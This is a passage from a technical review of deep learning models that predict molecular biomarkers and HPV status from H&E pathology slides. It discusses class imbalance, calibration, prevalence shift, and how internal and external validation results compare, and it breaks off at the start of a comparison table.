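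For *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers* (2024), Arslan, Schmidt and colleagues trained three models for each of 4,031 biomarkers, 12,093 in total. They accepted biomarkers with as few as ten positive patients and tested each model on a third of the patients, so some AUROCs probably rest on three or four positive patients. To limit false discoveries, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. On average, no more than about 5% of the biomarkers that pass should be flukes.

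The correction only guards against chance results. A biomarker can pass with an AUROC too low to be useful if there are enough patients. It can also pass if the model predicts it from a hospital's stain, because that correlation really exists in the data. Arslan and colleagues warn about both site-specific traits in TCGA slides and unreliable AUROCs for rare mutations. They also seem, from their description, to have used the same held-out patients to choose the final version of each model and to report its AUROC. That would bias the figures upwards, probably most for the rarest biomarkers.

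Neidlinger and colleagues screened almost 300 biomarkers in over 1,000 patients and found 20 with AUROCs above 0.80. In a cohort of that size, chance would rarely produce an AUROC that high unless only a handful of patients were positive for the biomarker. But some of the top 20 AUROCs are likely to be too high by chance, so their average would probably drop somewhat in new patients.

Tuning a model's settings is another way of picking the best of many results. Neidlinger and colleagues found that extensive tuning raised the average AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 on the patients used for tuning, but by less than 0.01 on external patients. The gain in one group was a poor predictor of the gain in the other (R² = 0.04).

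### What imbalance does in training

Rarity also affects what a model learns. A model that can't distinguish positive from negative patients minimises the usual logarithmic loss by giving every patient a score equal to the prevalence. At 10% prevalence, its average loss is then 0.33, compared with 0.69 if it gave every patient 0.5. Nine in ten terms in the loss come from negative patients, so training starts by pushing the scores down. These low scores match how rare the biomarker is, but with a threshold of 0.5 they can lead to the all-negative answers on the CPTAC slides.

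The greater danger is that the few positive patients share an irrelevant feature. For example, a training set might have 12 positive patients, six of them from one hospital that supplied only 5% of the negative patients. A model that detected only whether a patient came from that hospital would have a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95, which gives an AUROC of 0.725. It would perform as well on held-out patients from the same collection if they had the same mix of hospitals. Such an uneven split would be unlikely to arise by chance with 1,200 positive patients.

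### Weights, resampling and hard examples

The simplest remedy is to give each positive patient more weight in training. For 11 gene-mutation tasks on TCGA slides, *Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales* weights each class by 1 divided by its share of the data. With 10% positives, a positive patient has a weight of 10 and a negative one 1.11, so the two groups contribute equally to the loss and the model learns as if half of all patients were positive. An ideal model trained this way would give a score of 0.5 to a patient whose true probability of being positive was 10%, and 0.9 to a patient at 50%.

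Resampling does much the same by repeating positives (oversampling) or discarding negatives (undersampling). SMOTE, a popular variant, creates new positives by blending existing ones. The best evidence on whether this helps comes from ordinary clinical data. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten datasets with 605,842 patients, covering problems such as diabetes and death in intensive care. Oversampling lowered the AUROC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01. Balancing the classes also worsened calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. The Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

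Studies differ on whether recalibration can undo the damage from resampling. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations in which it did not always do so. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which used five public datasets and models built from decision trees, found that a single recalibration step was enough. The type of resampling may partly explain the difference. If resampling only changed the apparent prevalence, a simple formula can reverse the change. This worked for undersampling but not for SMOTE, whose synthetic patients also distort what a positive case looks like.

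The results on slides are more mixed. Luo and colleagues found that choosing training slides to suit the task, for instance by balancing the classes in each batch, beat random selection in several settings. In *Multi-Class Classification of Breast Cancer Subtypes Using ResNet Architectures on Histopathological Images*, balanced oversampling and focal loss (which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right) improved performance on two rarer subtypes but not on the others, where it sometimes fell, and there was no substantial gain overall. Waibel, Kramer and Müller (2026) report in *AutoMIL* that averaging several models improved performance mainly on imbalanced slide data. This is plausible because a model trained on few positives depends heavily on which ones are in its training set.

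Copying positive slides or giving them more weight in training doesn't add any new positive patients. If half of the positives came from one hospital, it also gives more weight to that hospital's stain.

Hard-example methods focus training on the cases a model has difficulty classifying. Zhang and colleagues pick out tiles with scores close to 0.5. On a positive slide, they sort these tiles into two clusters and label the higher-scoring cluster positive and the other negative. On a negative slide, they label all the hard tiles negative. This is meant to keep the model from relying on tissue that is easy to classify but irrelevant. Their full method, which also groups similar tiles, had the best AUROC for BRAF on the TCGA slides, 0.838, although it missed five of the eight mutations at the threshold they used. A tile can also be hard because it is blurred or because the laboratory result is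 wrong, and extra training on such tiles teaches the model the error.

### Thresholds and recalibration

Lowering the classification threshold is often a better fix than resampling the training data. In the simulations in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, it improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity as much as resampling did. However, a lower threshold reduces missed cases only by adding false alarms, and choosing it well requires data from positive patients. *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer* describes a commercial test whose developers used 130 slides, 27 of them with MSI, for internal validation and calibration. Even if all 27 scored above the chosen threshold, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 87%.

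That test can also return an indeterminate result. Luo and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy improves when it makes no call on uncertain slides. They made many predictions for each slide, each from a different part of the tile vectors, and treated disagreement between the predictions as uncertainty. Leaving out the most uncertain quarter of slides raised the AUROC for BRAF from 0.831 to 0.873. The higher figure applies only to the remaining slides, and patients whose slides were left out still need the laboratory test.

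Recalibration converts scores into realistic probabilities, using patients whose results are known. For example, it can convert a score of 0.6 into a 15% probability that the patient has the biomarker. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Neither method can rank a positive patient above a negative one who previously scored higher, so recalibration can't raise an AUROC from 0.70 to 0.89.

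Developers of pathology foundation models almost never report calibration, according to *SCALE* (2026). *SCALE* tested eight models and found that their probabilities were markedly less reliable for images on which pathologists disagreed. A single calibration figure for all patients could therefore hide unreliable probabilities in the cases where a doctor would most want help.

### When prevalence changes between hospitals

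Prevalence varies a good deal even between research collections. In the colorectal slides that Zhang and colleagues used, 13% of those from TCGA and 23% of those from CPTAC had MSI. A model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 would have a PPV of 40% on the TCGA slides and 57% on the CPTAC slides. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early oesophageal cancer, lists calibration, the decision rule and the way performance is measured as things developers need to revisit when prevalence changes.

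If only the prevalence has changed, the correction uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. A patient's new odds are the old odds multiplied by the odds of the new prevalence and divided by the odds of the old prevalence. For example, a patient with a 40% probability at a hospital where 15% of patients have the biomarker would have a 17% probability at one where 5% do.

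A new hospital usually has a different scanner and different patients as well as a different prevalence, and the scores alone can't separate the effects of these changes. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tested networks that identify dividing cells on images from a scanner that had supplied no training data. With its original threshold, the smaller network had an F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, of 0.725 out of a maximum of 1.0. A standard method that estimates the new prevalence from unlabelled scores and adjusts for it lowered F1 to 0.552. The scanner had shifted the scores, and the method treated the shift as a change in prevalence and amplified it.

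Another correction kept the share of positive calls the same as in training. It raised F1 to 0.760 at the cells' natural prevalence. But when the researchers resampled the cells so that only 20% were dividing, it lowered F1 from 0.609 to 0.566. Each method assumed something about prevalence that nobody could check without labels.

These were single cells, but a mutation model used on patients at a new hospital has the same problem. The safest solution is to run the laboratory test on a sample of local patients and recalibrate the model on the results. For a biomarker with 3% prevalence, a hospital would have to test about 1,000 patients to find 30 positives.

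## How well different biomarkers can be predicted across cancers

Researchers who study a single biomarker usually choose one they expect to be visible on the slide, as Kather and colleagues did with MSI. In broad surveys, researchers apply the same method to hundreds or thousands of biomarkers, including many that nobody has particular reason to expect to be visible. The typical biomarker in these surveys is only slightly predictable.

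### Two large surveys from 2024

Arslan and colleagues trained their 12,093 models on 10,954 TCGA slides from 8,890 patients across 32 cancer types. Half of the models had an AUROC of at least 0.644, a quarter reached 0.719, and the top 5% exceeded 0.834. At an AUROC of 0.644, the average scores of positive and negative patients are only about half a standard deviation apart.

The averages were similar across the different kinds of biomarker. They all come from three-fold cross-validation within TCGA, in which each model was trained on two thirds of the patients and tested on the remaining third.

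| Kind of biomarker | Models | Mean AUROC (internal) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard clinical biomarkers | 135 | 0.742 |
| Survival and response to treatment | 480 | 0.671 |
| High or low protein levels | 1,728 | 0.666 |
| Molecular subtypes and gene signatures | 810 | 0.653 |
| High or low gene activity | 3,090 | 0.637 |
| Mutations in single genes | 5,850 | 0.636 |

The standard clinical biomarkers are predicted best partly because they include tumour grade and microscopic subtype, which pathologists already read from the H&E slide. Models for kidney cancer subtypes reached an AUROC of 0.999. Among the molecular markers in this group, the AUROC was 0.806 for the oestrogen receptor and 0.744 for the progesterone receptor.

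A low AUROC in Arslan and colleagues' survey is weak evidence that a biomarker can't be predicted from histology images. Their models averaged 0.716 for MSI in colon cancer, whereas Kather and colleagues had reached 0.77 to 0.84 for colorectal cancer five years earlier with slides from the same collection. Arslan and colleagues trained every network from scratch, often on a few hundred patients, so they probably missed some signals that a pretrained encoder would detect.

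They also repeated the experiment on CPTAC slides for 176 gene-cancer combinations. Average AUROCs within each cancer ranged from 0.578 to 0.655 in TCGA and from 0.567 to 0.672 in CPTAC. They seem to have trained new models on the CPTAC slides. If so, the similar ranges suggest that mutations are about equally predictable in the two collections, but they don't show that a model trained on one would work on the other.

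*Screen Them All* (2024) trained one model to predict 1,228 molecular features across 70 cancers. The study used 47,960 slides from 38,984 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The labels came mainly from a sequencing test of 505 genes that compares each tumour with the patient's normal DNA. The tile encoder, Virchow2, was pretrained on about three million slides.

The researchers then examined 7,208 test samples from the hospital's 15 most common cancers. Predictions for 391 genetic alterations met their minimum standards for AUROC, sensitivity and specificity, with a mean AUROC of 0.84. A stricter standard left 80 biomarkers with a mean of 0.89. These averages exclude every biomarker that fell short of the standards, so they can't be compared with the 0.636 that Arslan and colleagues found for all the mutations they tried.

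The same model was also tested externally on 9,340 TCGA cases, with thresholds fixed beforehand. *Screen Them All* reports a mean AUROC of 0.87 for 27 genes, with a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.60. This is good evidence that some mutations can be predicted at hospitals that supplied no training labels. The result provides little evidence about the average mutation, because the 27 genes were among those the model predicted best in the first test.

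Predictions were generally better for primary tumours than for metastases. In colorectal cancer, 61 genes met the standard in primary tumours and 30 in metastases, although the smaller number of metastatic samples probably explains part of the gap.

Many of the best-predicted alterations were closely tied to a tumour subtype defined by its appearance under the microscope. In breast cancer, CDH1 mutations are typical of invasive lobular carcinoma, whose cells lose their attachment to one another and often spread in single file. The CDH1 score identified this subtype with an AUROC of 0.93 at the researchers' own hospital and 0.95 in TCGA. In kidney cancer, the score for VHL mutations identified the clear cell subtype with an AUROC of 0.93. Pathologists can recognise both subtypes themselves, so part of the mutation prediction may be information the hospital already has.

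### What the tumour type alone can predict

The problem is greater when researchers test several cancers together. In *Pan-Cancer Prediction of Genomic Alterations from H&E Whole-Slide Images*, Ma, Nishikubo and colleagues (2026) studied 437 patients at a hospital in Osaka who had 26 types of cancer and had undergone gene-panel testing as part of their care. Most of the 1,023 possible alterations they defined were so rare that the researchers compared foundation models on only the eight most common. TITAN did best, with a median AUROC of 0.77 in cross-validation.

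They then trained an attention model on individual tiles. For mutations in APC, a gene that many colorectal cancers lose early in development, the AUROC on held-out patients was 0.916. But 78.4% of the APC-mutated tumours were colorectal, so most of the pairs compared in calculating that AUROC consisted of a mutated colorectal tumour and an unmutated tumour from another organ. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising colorectal tissue.

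By a rough calculation, knowing only the organ could be enough to predict APC mutations with a high AUROC. The hospital had 67 colorectal patients. If three quarters of them carried an APC mutation, a rule that called every colorectal tumour positive and every other tumour negative would have a sensitivity of 0.78, a specificity of about 0.95 and an AUROC of about 0.87.

Among the 21 colorectal patients in the test set, the model's AUROC was 0.714. Ma and colleagues say the drop confirms that tumour type had inflated the overall AUROC. They are probably right, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.397 to 1.000, so 21 patients are too few to show whether the model detects APC mutations at all.

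The solution is to compare the slide model with a baseline that uses only the tumour type. The baseline gives every patient with the same cancer the same prediction, based on how common the biomarker is in that cancer. Because the diagnosis is already in the patient's record, a slide model is useful only to the extent that it predicts the biomarker better than this baseline.

Sartori, Rollo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images*, built such a comparison into their study. Their model, Hist2Sig, predicts mutational signatures, the characteristic patterns of DNA errors that different causes leave behind. Tobacco smoke produces one pattern, ultraviolet light another, and faulty mismatch repair several more. Software estimates each signature's contribution by solving

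M ≈ S × E

where M lists how often each type of mutation occurs in the tumour, S describes the known signatures, and E contains the number of mutations due to each one. Hist2Sig tries to predict E from the slide. It covers 30 signatures, ten of them with no known cause.

The researchers trained the model on 7,063 TCGA patients across 29 cancer types, using a pretrained encoder and attention pooling. They trained it to predict the 30 counts, reconstruct the tumour's mutations from those counts, and rank the three largest signatures correctly. The baseline was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) whose only input was the tumour type.

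To compare the two, Sartori and colleagues measured what share of each tumour's three largest signatures appeared among the three largest predictions. In five-fold cross-validation, Hist2Sig averaged higher than the baseline in 19 of the 29 cancers. It led by 0.30 in colon cancer, 0.20 in prostate cancer, 0.18 in glioblastoma (an aggressive brain tumour) and 0.17 in endometrial cancer. A lead of 0.30 means nearly one more correct signature out of three per patient, on average. The baseline did better in the other ten cancers, but never by more than 0.06.

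MSI probably explains much of the large gain in colon cancer. Tumours with faulty mismatch repair have their own mutational signatures and a recognisable appearance, so a baseline that makes the same prediction for every colon cancer must get many of them wrong. But in lung cancer, the tobacco signature is so common that knowing the organ is nearly enough to predict it.

The external test included only 193 CPTAC patients across five cancers. Hist2Sig outperformed the baseline by 0.15 in glioblastoma and 0.13 in pancreatic cancer. The baseline did better by 0.02 in lung adenocarcinoma, 0.05 in squamous lung cancer and 0.11 in kidney cancer. The slide therefore added information in two of the five cancers. The model also underestimated the total number of mutations in CPTAC and often overestimated it in TCGA, so its counts are less reliable than its rankings.

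Hist2Sig's predicted mix of signatures closely resembled the measured one in most TCGA cancers, with a median cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical proportions). In CPTAC the medians were still 0.65 to 0.78, but the baseline scored significantly higher than Hist2Sig in squamous lung cancer and kidney cancer. Without the baseline, the results would have looked much stronger. Some signatures occur in almost every tumour, so a prediction can score well without containing anything specific to the patient.

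Every study that pools cancers needs this baseline. In a study of a single cancer, the baseline gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 and any model with a higher AUROC beats it. It is more useful there to compare the model with the subtype the pathologist recorded. For example, a CDH1 model for breast cancer should beat a rule that calls every lobular carcinoma mutated.

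### The fall from internal to external testing

In *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, Jang, Yim and Lee (2026) reviewed 110 studies, of which 42 predicted MSI and 26 predicted mutations. They rated each study with two standard tools. PROBAST assesses the risk of bias from the choice of patients, the model's inputs, the reference result and the analysis. TRIPOD+AI assesses how completely the researchers reported their work.

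One review concluded that only MSI prediction was close to clinical use. The studies it covered differed too much for a meta-analysis, few examined calibration, and many were retrospective and came from a single centre. Jang and colleagues also warn that groups with disappointing results are less likely to publish them.

Accuracy can fall at a new institution. Tien and colleagues (2026) trained a combination of attention, transformer and graph models on TCGA and tested it on colorectal cancers from CPTAC. The AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for MSI, from 0.87 to 0.76 for BRAF and from 0.64 to 0.61 for KRAS. Above-chance accuracy fell by about 30% for both MSI and BRAF, and by about 20% for KRAS, which was predicted less accurately to begin with.

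A model's AUROC does not always fall on external data. Echle and colleagues (2020) trained an MSI model on 7,311 patients from four collections. Its AUROC was 0.92 internally and 0.95 to 0.96 on 2,302 patients from a separate English programme. Yamashita and colleagues (2021) developed an MSI model on 100 slides from Stanford, and its AUROC fell from 0.931 internally to 0.779 on TCGA. The contrast suggests that large and varied training data matter a great deal, although the test patients also differed.

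Internal results can also mislead researchers about which model is better. *Inferring Clinically Relevant Molecular Subtypes of Pancreatic Cancer from Routine Histopathology* (2026) compares a new model, PanSubNet, with a standard attention model. In internal testing, the standard model had an AUROC of 0.97 and PanSubNet 0.88. On external data from TCGA, they performed about equally, with AUROCs of 0.83 for the standard model and 0.84 for PanSubNet. Judging from the published percentages, the external test included only 75 patients, of whom PanSubNet classified 57 correctly and the standard model 56.

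The most striking internal results need the most caution. Jang and colleagues list a single-centre study of 435 colorectal patients by Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the BRAF researchers above) that reported AUROCs of 0.895 for KRAS and 0.936 for NRAS. Niehues and colleagues (2023), who trained on 2,190 patients and tested on another 2,448, got only 0.52 to 0.67 for KRAS, NRAS and PIK3CA. Popa and colleagues conclude that promising single-centre results for these genes have not generalised consistently. KRAS may still be predictable, though, since the transformer in *Fully transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology*, developed with data from more than 13,000 patients, reached an AUROC of about 0.80 for it.

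### A ranking from external tests

The table below contains only external results. The pancreatic figure comes from the PanSubNet study and the rest from Jang and colleagues' review.

| External AUROC | Biomarker and cancer | External cohort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or above | MSI, colorectal | YCR-BCIP, England (2,302 patients) | 0.95–0.96 |
| | Epstein–Barr virus, stomach | MultiCenter-STAD (417 cases) | 0.94 |
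| | Gene-activity subtypes, colon | PRODIGE-13 (407 cases) | 0.92–0.94 |
| 0.80–0.89 | MSI, stomach | Seoul St. Mary's Hospital (383 patients) | 0.87 |
| | Gene-activity subtypes, pancreas | TCGA (75 patients) | 0.84 |
| 0.70–0.79 | MSI, colorectal | CPTAC | 0.78 |
| | BRAF mutation, colorectal | CPTAC | 0.76 |
| Below 0.70 | IDH mutation, bile duct | Three hospitals (150 patients) | 0.66 |
| | KRAS mutation, colorectal | CPTAC | 0.61 |
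| No single band | Homologous recombination deficiency and immune or stromal signatures, several cancers | CPTAC and DACHS | 0.62–0.96 |

MSI appears in two bands for the same cancer, so a difference of 0.1 between biomarkers means little unless the same model predicted both in the same patients. The three CPTAC rows for colorectal cancer come from one model and support ranking MSI as the most predictable, followed by BRAF and then KRAS, though the gap between MSI and BRAF is small.

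A mutation can also be much easier to predict in one cancer than in another. IDH mutations were hard to predict in bile duct cancer. But IDH in glioma, a group of brain tumours, was among the 27 genes that *Screen Them All* confirmed in TCGA, where AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. An IDH mutation is part of the definition of some gliomas, so in the brain it marks a distinct kind of tumour with its own appearance. At Memorial Sloan Kettering, the IDH1 score identified one of these gliomas, oligodendroglioma, with an AUROC of 0.89.

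It is harder to say how well homologous recombination deficiency can be predicted. Cells with this defect can't accurately repair breaks across both strands of DNA, and their tumours often respond to drugs called PARP inhibitors. The wide range in the table comes from *Regression-based Deep-Learning predicts molecular biomarkers from pathology slides* and also covers immune and stromal signatures. Schirris and colleagues (2022) reached an AUROC of up to 0.81 in TCGA's breast cancers. That may partly reflect breast cancer subtype, since Couture describes a drop in performance after researchers corrected for subtype. Hist2Sig provides a little evidence of a signal beyond tumour type, because it correctly placed a signature of the defect among the top three in eight breast cancers, while the baseline did so in none.

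The evidence on breast cancer receptors comes mostly from internal validation. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.901 for the progesterone receptor and 0.748 for the androgen receptor in surgical specimens from one hospital. The progesterone receptor result is well above the 0.744 that Arslan and colleagues found in TCGA, but the two studies used different patients as well as different models.

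Better encoders improve predictions but don't remove the differences between biomarkers. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) compares ten encoders before and after extra training meant to make them more robust. For MSI in CPTAC's colon cancers, the original encoders had AUROCs from 0.812 to 0.899, and all ten improved, to between 0.837 and 0.927. After the extra training, H-Optimus-0, one of the best encoders, had an AUROC of 0.926 for MSI but only 0.699 for PIK3CA mutations, a larger gap than between the best and worst encoders for MSI.

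### Why some biomarkers are more predictable than others

Prevalence does not seem to explain why some biomarkers are easier to predict than others, even though a model has more to learn from when more patients are positive. Arslan and colleagues found no clear relationship between a biomarker's AUROC and either its prevalence or the number of patients. These two factors mainly affected how much the results varied between the three models for each biomarker. *Screen Them All* also found no strong correlation between AUROC and the share of positive training samples. In colorectal cancer, about 40% of tumours have a KRAS mutation and only 10 to 20% have MSI, yet MSI is far easier to predict. Arslan and colleagues' survey had a ten-patient minimum, so it did not test the rarest biomarkers.

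Arslan and colleagues trained another 12,093 models on tumour purity alone, which is the share of cells in a sample that are cancer cells. These models could not predict the biomarkers. For some biomarkers, however, the slide models predicted somewhat better on purer samples.

How well a biomarker can be predicted most plausibly depends on how broadly the molecular change affects the cell and its surroundings. The top of the table contains a DNA repair failure that provokes an immune response, a virus, and subtypes defined by the activity of many genes. KRAS is a single gene in a growth pathway that other mutations, including those in BRAF, can also activate. Two tumours can therefore have the same overactive pathway, and perhaps look similar, even though only one has a KRAS mutation.

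An earlier study by Gustav and colleagues (2024) gives this idea some indirect support. They trained a model only on MSI and found that it also flagged more than 75% of tumours with mutations in POLE, a gene that helps cells copy DNA accurately. Failure of POLE also produces a very large number of mutations, so the model had apparently learned the tissue's response to the mutations, whichever fault had caused them.

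But the broad survey only weakly supports the idea. Arslan and colleagues expected molecular subtypes to affect tissue more than single mutations do, but the average AUROC was 0.653 for subtypes and 0.636 for mutations. They caution that the two groups differ in sample size and prevalence. A more direct test would count how many other genes change activity when each mutation is present, then check whether mutations that affect more genes have higher AUROCs.

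Label quality probably affects performance too. Saillard and colleagues (2023) predicted pancreatic cancer subtypes with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86 on external data. These rose to as much as 0.95 in tumours that contained only one subtype, although those tumours may have been easier cases.

Arslan and colleagues counted a gene as mutated if it contained any small change, whether or not that change affected the tumour. These labels can be misleading because tumours with faulty DNA repair collect harmless changes in many genes, and a model that recognises those tumours will seem to predict mutations in all of those genes. This may explain why endometrial, colon and stomach cancer, in which MSI is relatively common, had the most genes with an AUROC of at least 0.70. *Screen Them All* counted only changes thought to drive cancer, but colorectal and endometrial cancer still had the most predictable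 genes.

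## HPV status: a viral infection with a visible tissue pattern

Epstein–Barr virus status in stomach cancer was among the best-predicted targets in the external results, and HPV status should be similarly predictable. HPV causes many cancers of the oropharynx, the part of the throat that includes the tonsils and the base of the tongue, by disabling two of the cell's main controls on growth.

### From viral proteins to tissue pattern

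The virus makes two cancer-causing proteins, E6 and E7. Wang, Khurram and colleagues (2022), in *Rank the triplets*, explain that E6 makes the cell break down p53, the protein encoded by the gene TP53, while E7 disables another tumour suppressor, Rb. Without p53 and Rb, cells keep dividing when they should stop. Rb also normally limits production of the protein p16, so p16 builds up once E7 has disabled Rb. In throat cancers without HPV, the gene for p16 is nearly always mutated or lost, as Mehanna, Nankivell and colleagues (2023) note in *Prognostic Implications of p16 and HPV discordance in oropharyngeal cancer*. Laboratories therefore use an antibody stain for p16 as a substitute for testing for the virus. They call a tumour positive if at least 70% of its cells stain moderately or strongly.

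Wang and colleagues cite three-year survival of 82% for HPV-positive head and neck cancer and 57% for HPV-negative disease. Several trials have tested milder treatment for HPV-positive patients to spare them long-term side effects.

HPV-negative tumours often resemble the surface lining they grew from, with flat cells that fill with keratin, the tough protein in skin and nails. HPV-positive tumours often make little keratin. *CLEAR-HPV* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) describes many of them as basaloid, meaning that their cells are small and tightly packed, with dark, fairly uniform nuclei, roughly as expected of cells that keep dividing instead of maturing. In *SCALE*, editing tissue from one pattern towards the other shifted a model's HPV prediction. HPV-positive tumours also tend to have more lymphocytes (B cells, T cells and related immune cells) and fewer macrophages, according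 to *A Novel Deep Learning Algorithm for Human Papillomavirus Infection Prediction* (2023).

Wang and colleagues' image score correlated more strongly with the activity of genes involved in copying DNA (up to 0.53) than with the activity of the p16 gene (0.22). So the score seems to track cell division more closely than p16.

*An Aggregation of Aggregation Methods in Computational Pathology* (2022) notes that clinicians have catalogued many differences between HPV-positive and HPV-negative tumours, but that no single one is distinct enough to settle the diagnosis by eye.

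### How accurate the models are

*Data from Deep Learning Predicts HPV Association in Oropharyngeal Squamous Cell Carcinomas* (Wuerdemann, Klussmann and colleagues, 2023) summarises a German group's 2021 comparison of a model with pathologists. The model had an AUROC of 0.80 on 273 patients from Giessen and Cologne. Four pathologists who judged H&E slides from 152 patients had a median AUROC of 0.74, and they often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.37 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). These results suggest that people can also see some of the pattern. They are only weak evidence that the model does better than people, because the gap in AUROC is small and the two figures come from different numbers of patients.

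*Predicting HPV association using deep learning and regular H&E stains* (Klein, Wuerdemann and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, used a much larger set of 906 people with oropharyngeal cancer from four European hospitals and TCGA. The group trained the model on 267 of them and tested it on the other 639. The AUROC was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.90), with a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.80.

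Heidelberg and Maastricht supplied no training patients, and the model did about as well there (AUROC 0.85 and 0.83) as overall. Cologne supplied 233 of the 267 training patients, yet its AUROC was only 0.78, the lowest of the four hospitals. A model that relied heavily on the look of one hospital's slides should have done best at that hospital. Klein and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.88 by excluding patients whose tiles gave inconsistent scores, but that left 278 of 536 patients with primary tumours without a result.

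More recent studies are smaller and haven't clearly improved on this. Qin and colleagues, who mainly wanted to explain a model's predictions, trained a standard attention model on 102 TCGA patients and got an AUROC of 0.86 in cross-validation. On 112 CPTAC patients, all HPV-negative, the model wrongly classified about 30% as positive. They also tested it on 146 patients with cervical cancer, 138 of whom were HPV-positive. The positive predictive value was 0.98, but calling every patient positive would have given 0.95. The AUROC was 0.68, and with only eight negative patients, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.85.

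*A Weakly Supervised Approach for HPV Status Prediction in Oropharyngeal Carcinoma* (2025) reports an accuracy of 78.9% on 123 slides, 113 from a Naples hospital and ten from TCGA. But in ten rounds of cross-validation, accuracy on the held-out test slides averaged 56.5%, while calling every slide negative would have been right 63% of the time. The AUROC averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.18 to 1.00. The 78.9% covers all 123 slides, so it almost certainly includes slides on which the model had trained. Each test set had only about 12 slides, which explains the wide range in AUROC better than it explains the low average.

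The researchers also tested the model on 35 further slides, all HPV-negative, and it classified 33 (94%) correctly. Because there were no HPV-positive slides, the test measures specificity but not sensitivity. The slides came from the hospital that had supplied most of the training slides, so this wasn't external validation in the usual sense.

### When the reference tests disagree

A p16 stain is only an indirect sign of HPV, and it can be positive in a tumour without the virus. A DNA test detects the virus directly, but a positive result doesn't prove that the virus contributed to the cancer. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a significant minority of patients had HPV DNA in the tumour but no detectable E6 or E7 activity. Testing for viral RNA gives better evidence that the virus is active, but it is technically harder.

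Mehanna and colleagues measured the disagreement in 7,654 patients with oropharyngeal cancer from nine countries. The HPV tests used PCR or in situ hybridisation to detect viral DNA or RNA.

| p16 stain | HPV test | Patients | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 3,390 (44.3%) | 81.1% |
| Positive | Negative | 415 (5.4%) | 54.7% |
| Negative | Positive | 289 (3.8%) | 53.2% |
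| Negative | Negative | 3,560 (46.5%) | 40.4% |

About one in nine p16-positive patients had no detectable HPV, but the share varied a lot between places. It was 2 of 135 in Toronto and 28 of 95 in Barcelona. HPV was much rarer in Barcelona, so false positives made up more of the positives there, even though the stain was no less specific (3.7% of HPV-negative tumours were p16-positive, compared with 5.7% in Toronto). p16 labels from a region with little HPV will therefore give a model a larger share of mislabelled positive examples.

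This also limits a model's measured performance. A model that identified HPV perfectly in these 7,654 patients would have a sensitivity of 89%, a specificity of 92% and an AUROC of 0.91 if researchers graded it against p16. The true figures are probably a little lower, because the French and Dutch hospitals tested only p16-positive tumours for HPV and assumed the others were negative. Klein and colleagues had both p16 and DNA results for 88% of their patients, so wrong labels can explain less of their model's shortfall.

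The Naples model, which learned from p16 labels, misclassified 26 of the 123 slides. On four of the 26, it disagreed with p16 but agreed with INNO-LiPA, a test for HPV DNA. The researchers suggest that it may have detected features of real infection. That's possible, but when two tests disagree, a model that contradicts one automatically agrees with the other. Judging the suggestion also requires knowing how often the model agreed with p16 on such slides. If the tests disagreed on 9% of slides, as in Mehanna and colleagues' data, there would be about 11 among the 123. A model that made mistakes at random on 21% of slides would agree with the DNA test on two or three of those. Four is not much more than that, and the model's average AUROC of 0.53 gives little reason to favour the researchers' explanation. At least six of the other errors can be explained by folds, tears or marks on the glass.

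Klein and colleagues examined four of their model's most confident mistakes. Two patients it wrongly classified as HPV-positive had tested positive for p16 but not for HPV DNA, and they lived for 6.6 and 12.3 years. Two it wrongly classified as negative were positive on both tests and died within about five months. Klein and colleagues didn't choose these patients for their survival, which makes the pattern more interesting, but four patients are too few to establish it.

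When p16 and HPV tests disagree, whether a model's call is wrong depends on what the label is for. A model meant to replace the p16 stain is wrong whenever it disagrees with p16. For a model meant to detect the virus, a negative call on a p16-positive, HPV-negative tumour is correct. If the purpose is to find patients who could have milder treatment, a positive call on either discordant group would be dangerous, because only 53 to 55% of those patients survived five years. The best label for that purpose is positive on both tests. Researchers could leave discordant patients out of the main accuracy figure, report the model's scores for them separately, and test their tumours for E6 and E7 RNA.

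### Virus or anatomical site

HPV now accounts for 60 to 80% of oropharyngeal cancers in North America and northern Europe, but it is rare in cancers elsewhere in the head and neck, such as the mouth and larynx. Most of TCGA's head and neck tumours come from these other sites. Klein and colleagues kept only 21 of the 450 TCGA patients after excluding tumours outside the oropharynx and patients with missing data.

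In a mixed collection like this, a model could score well by recognising where the tumour grew. Tonsils are full of lymphocytes even in healthy people, and a slide from the tongue may include muscle. Wang and colleagues' TCGA set had 48 HPV-positive and 364 HPV-negative patients. If 30 of the positive tumours and 20 of the negative ones were oropharyngeal (these two numbers are invented), a rule that called every oropharyngeal tumour positive would have an AUROC of 0.79 without using any information about the virus.

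The published results roughly fit this worry. For comparison, *Slideflow* (Dolezal, Kochanny and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on 262 patients from Chicago and tested it on TCGA.

| Study | Test patients | Tumour sites | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
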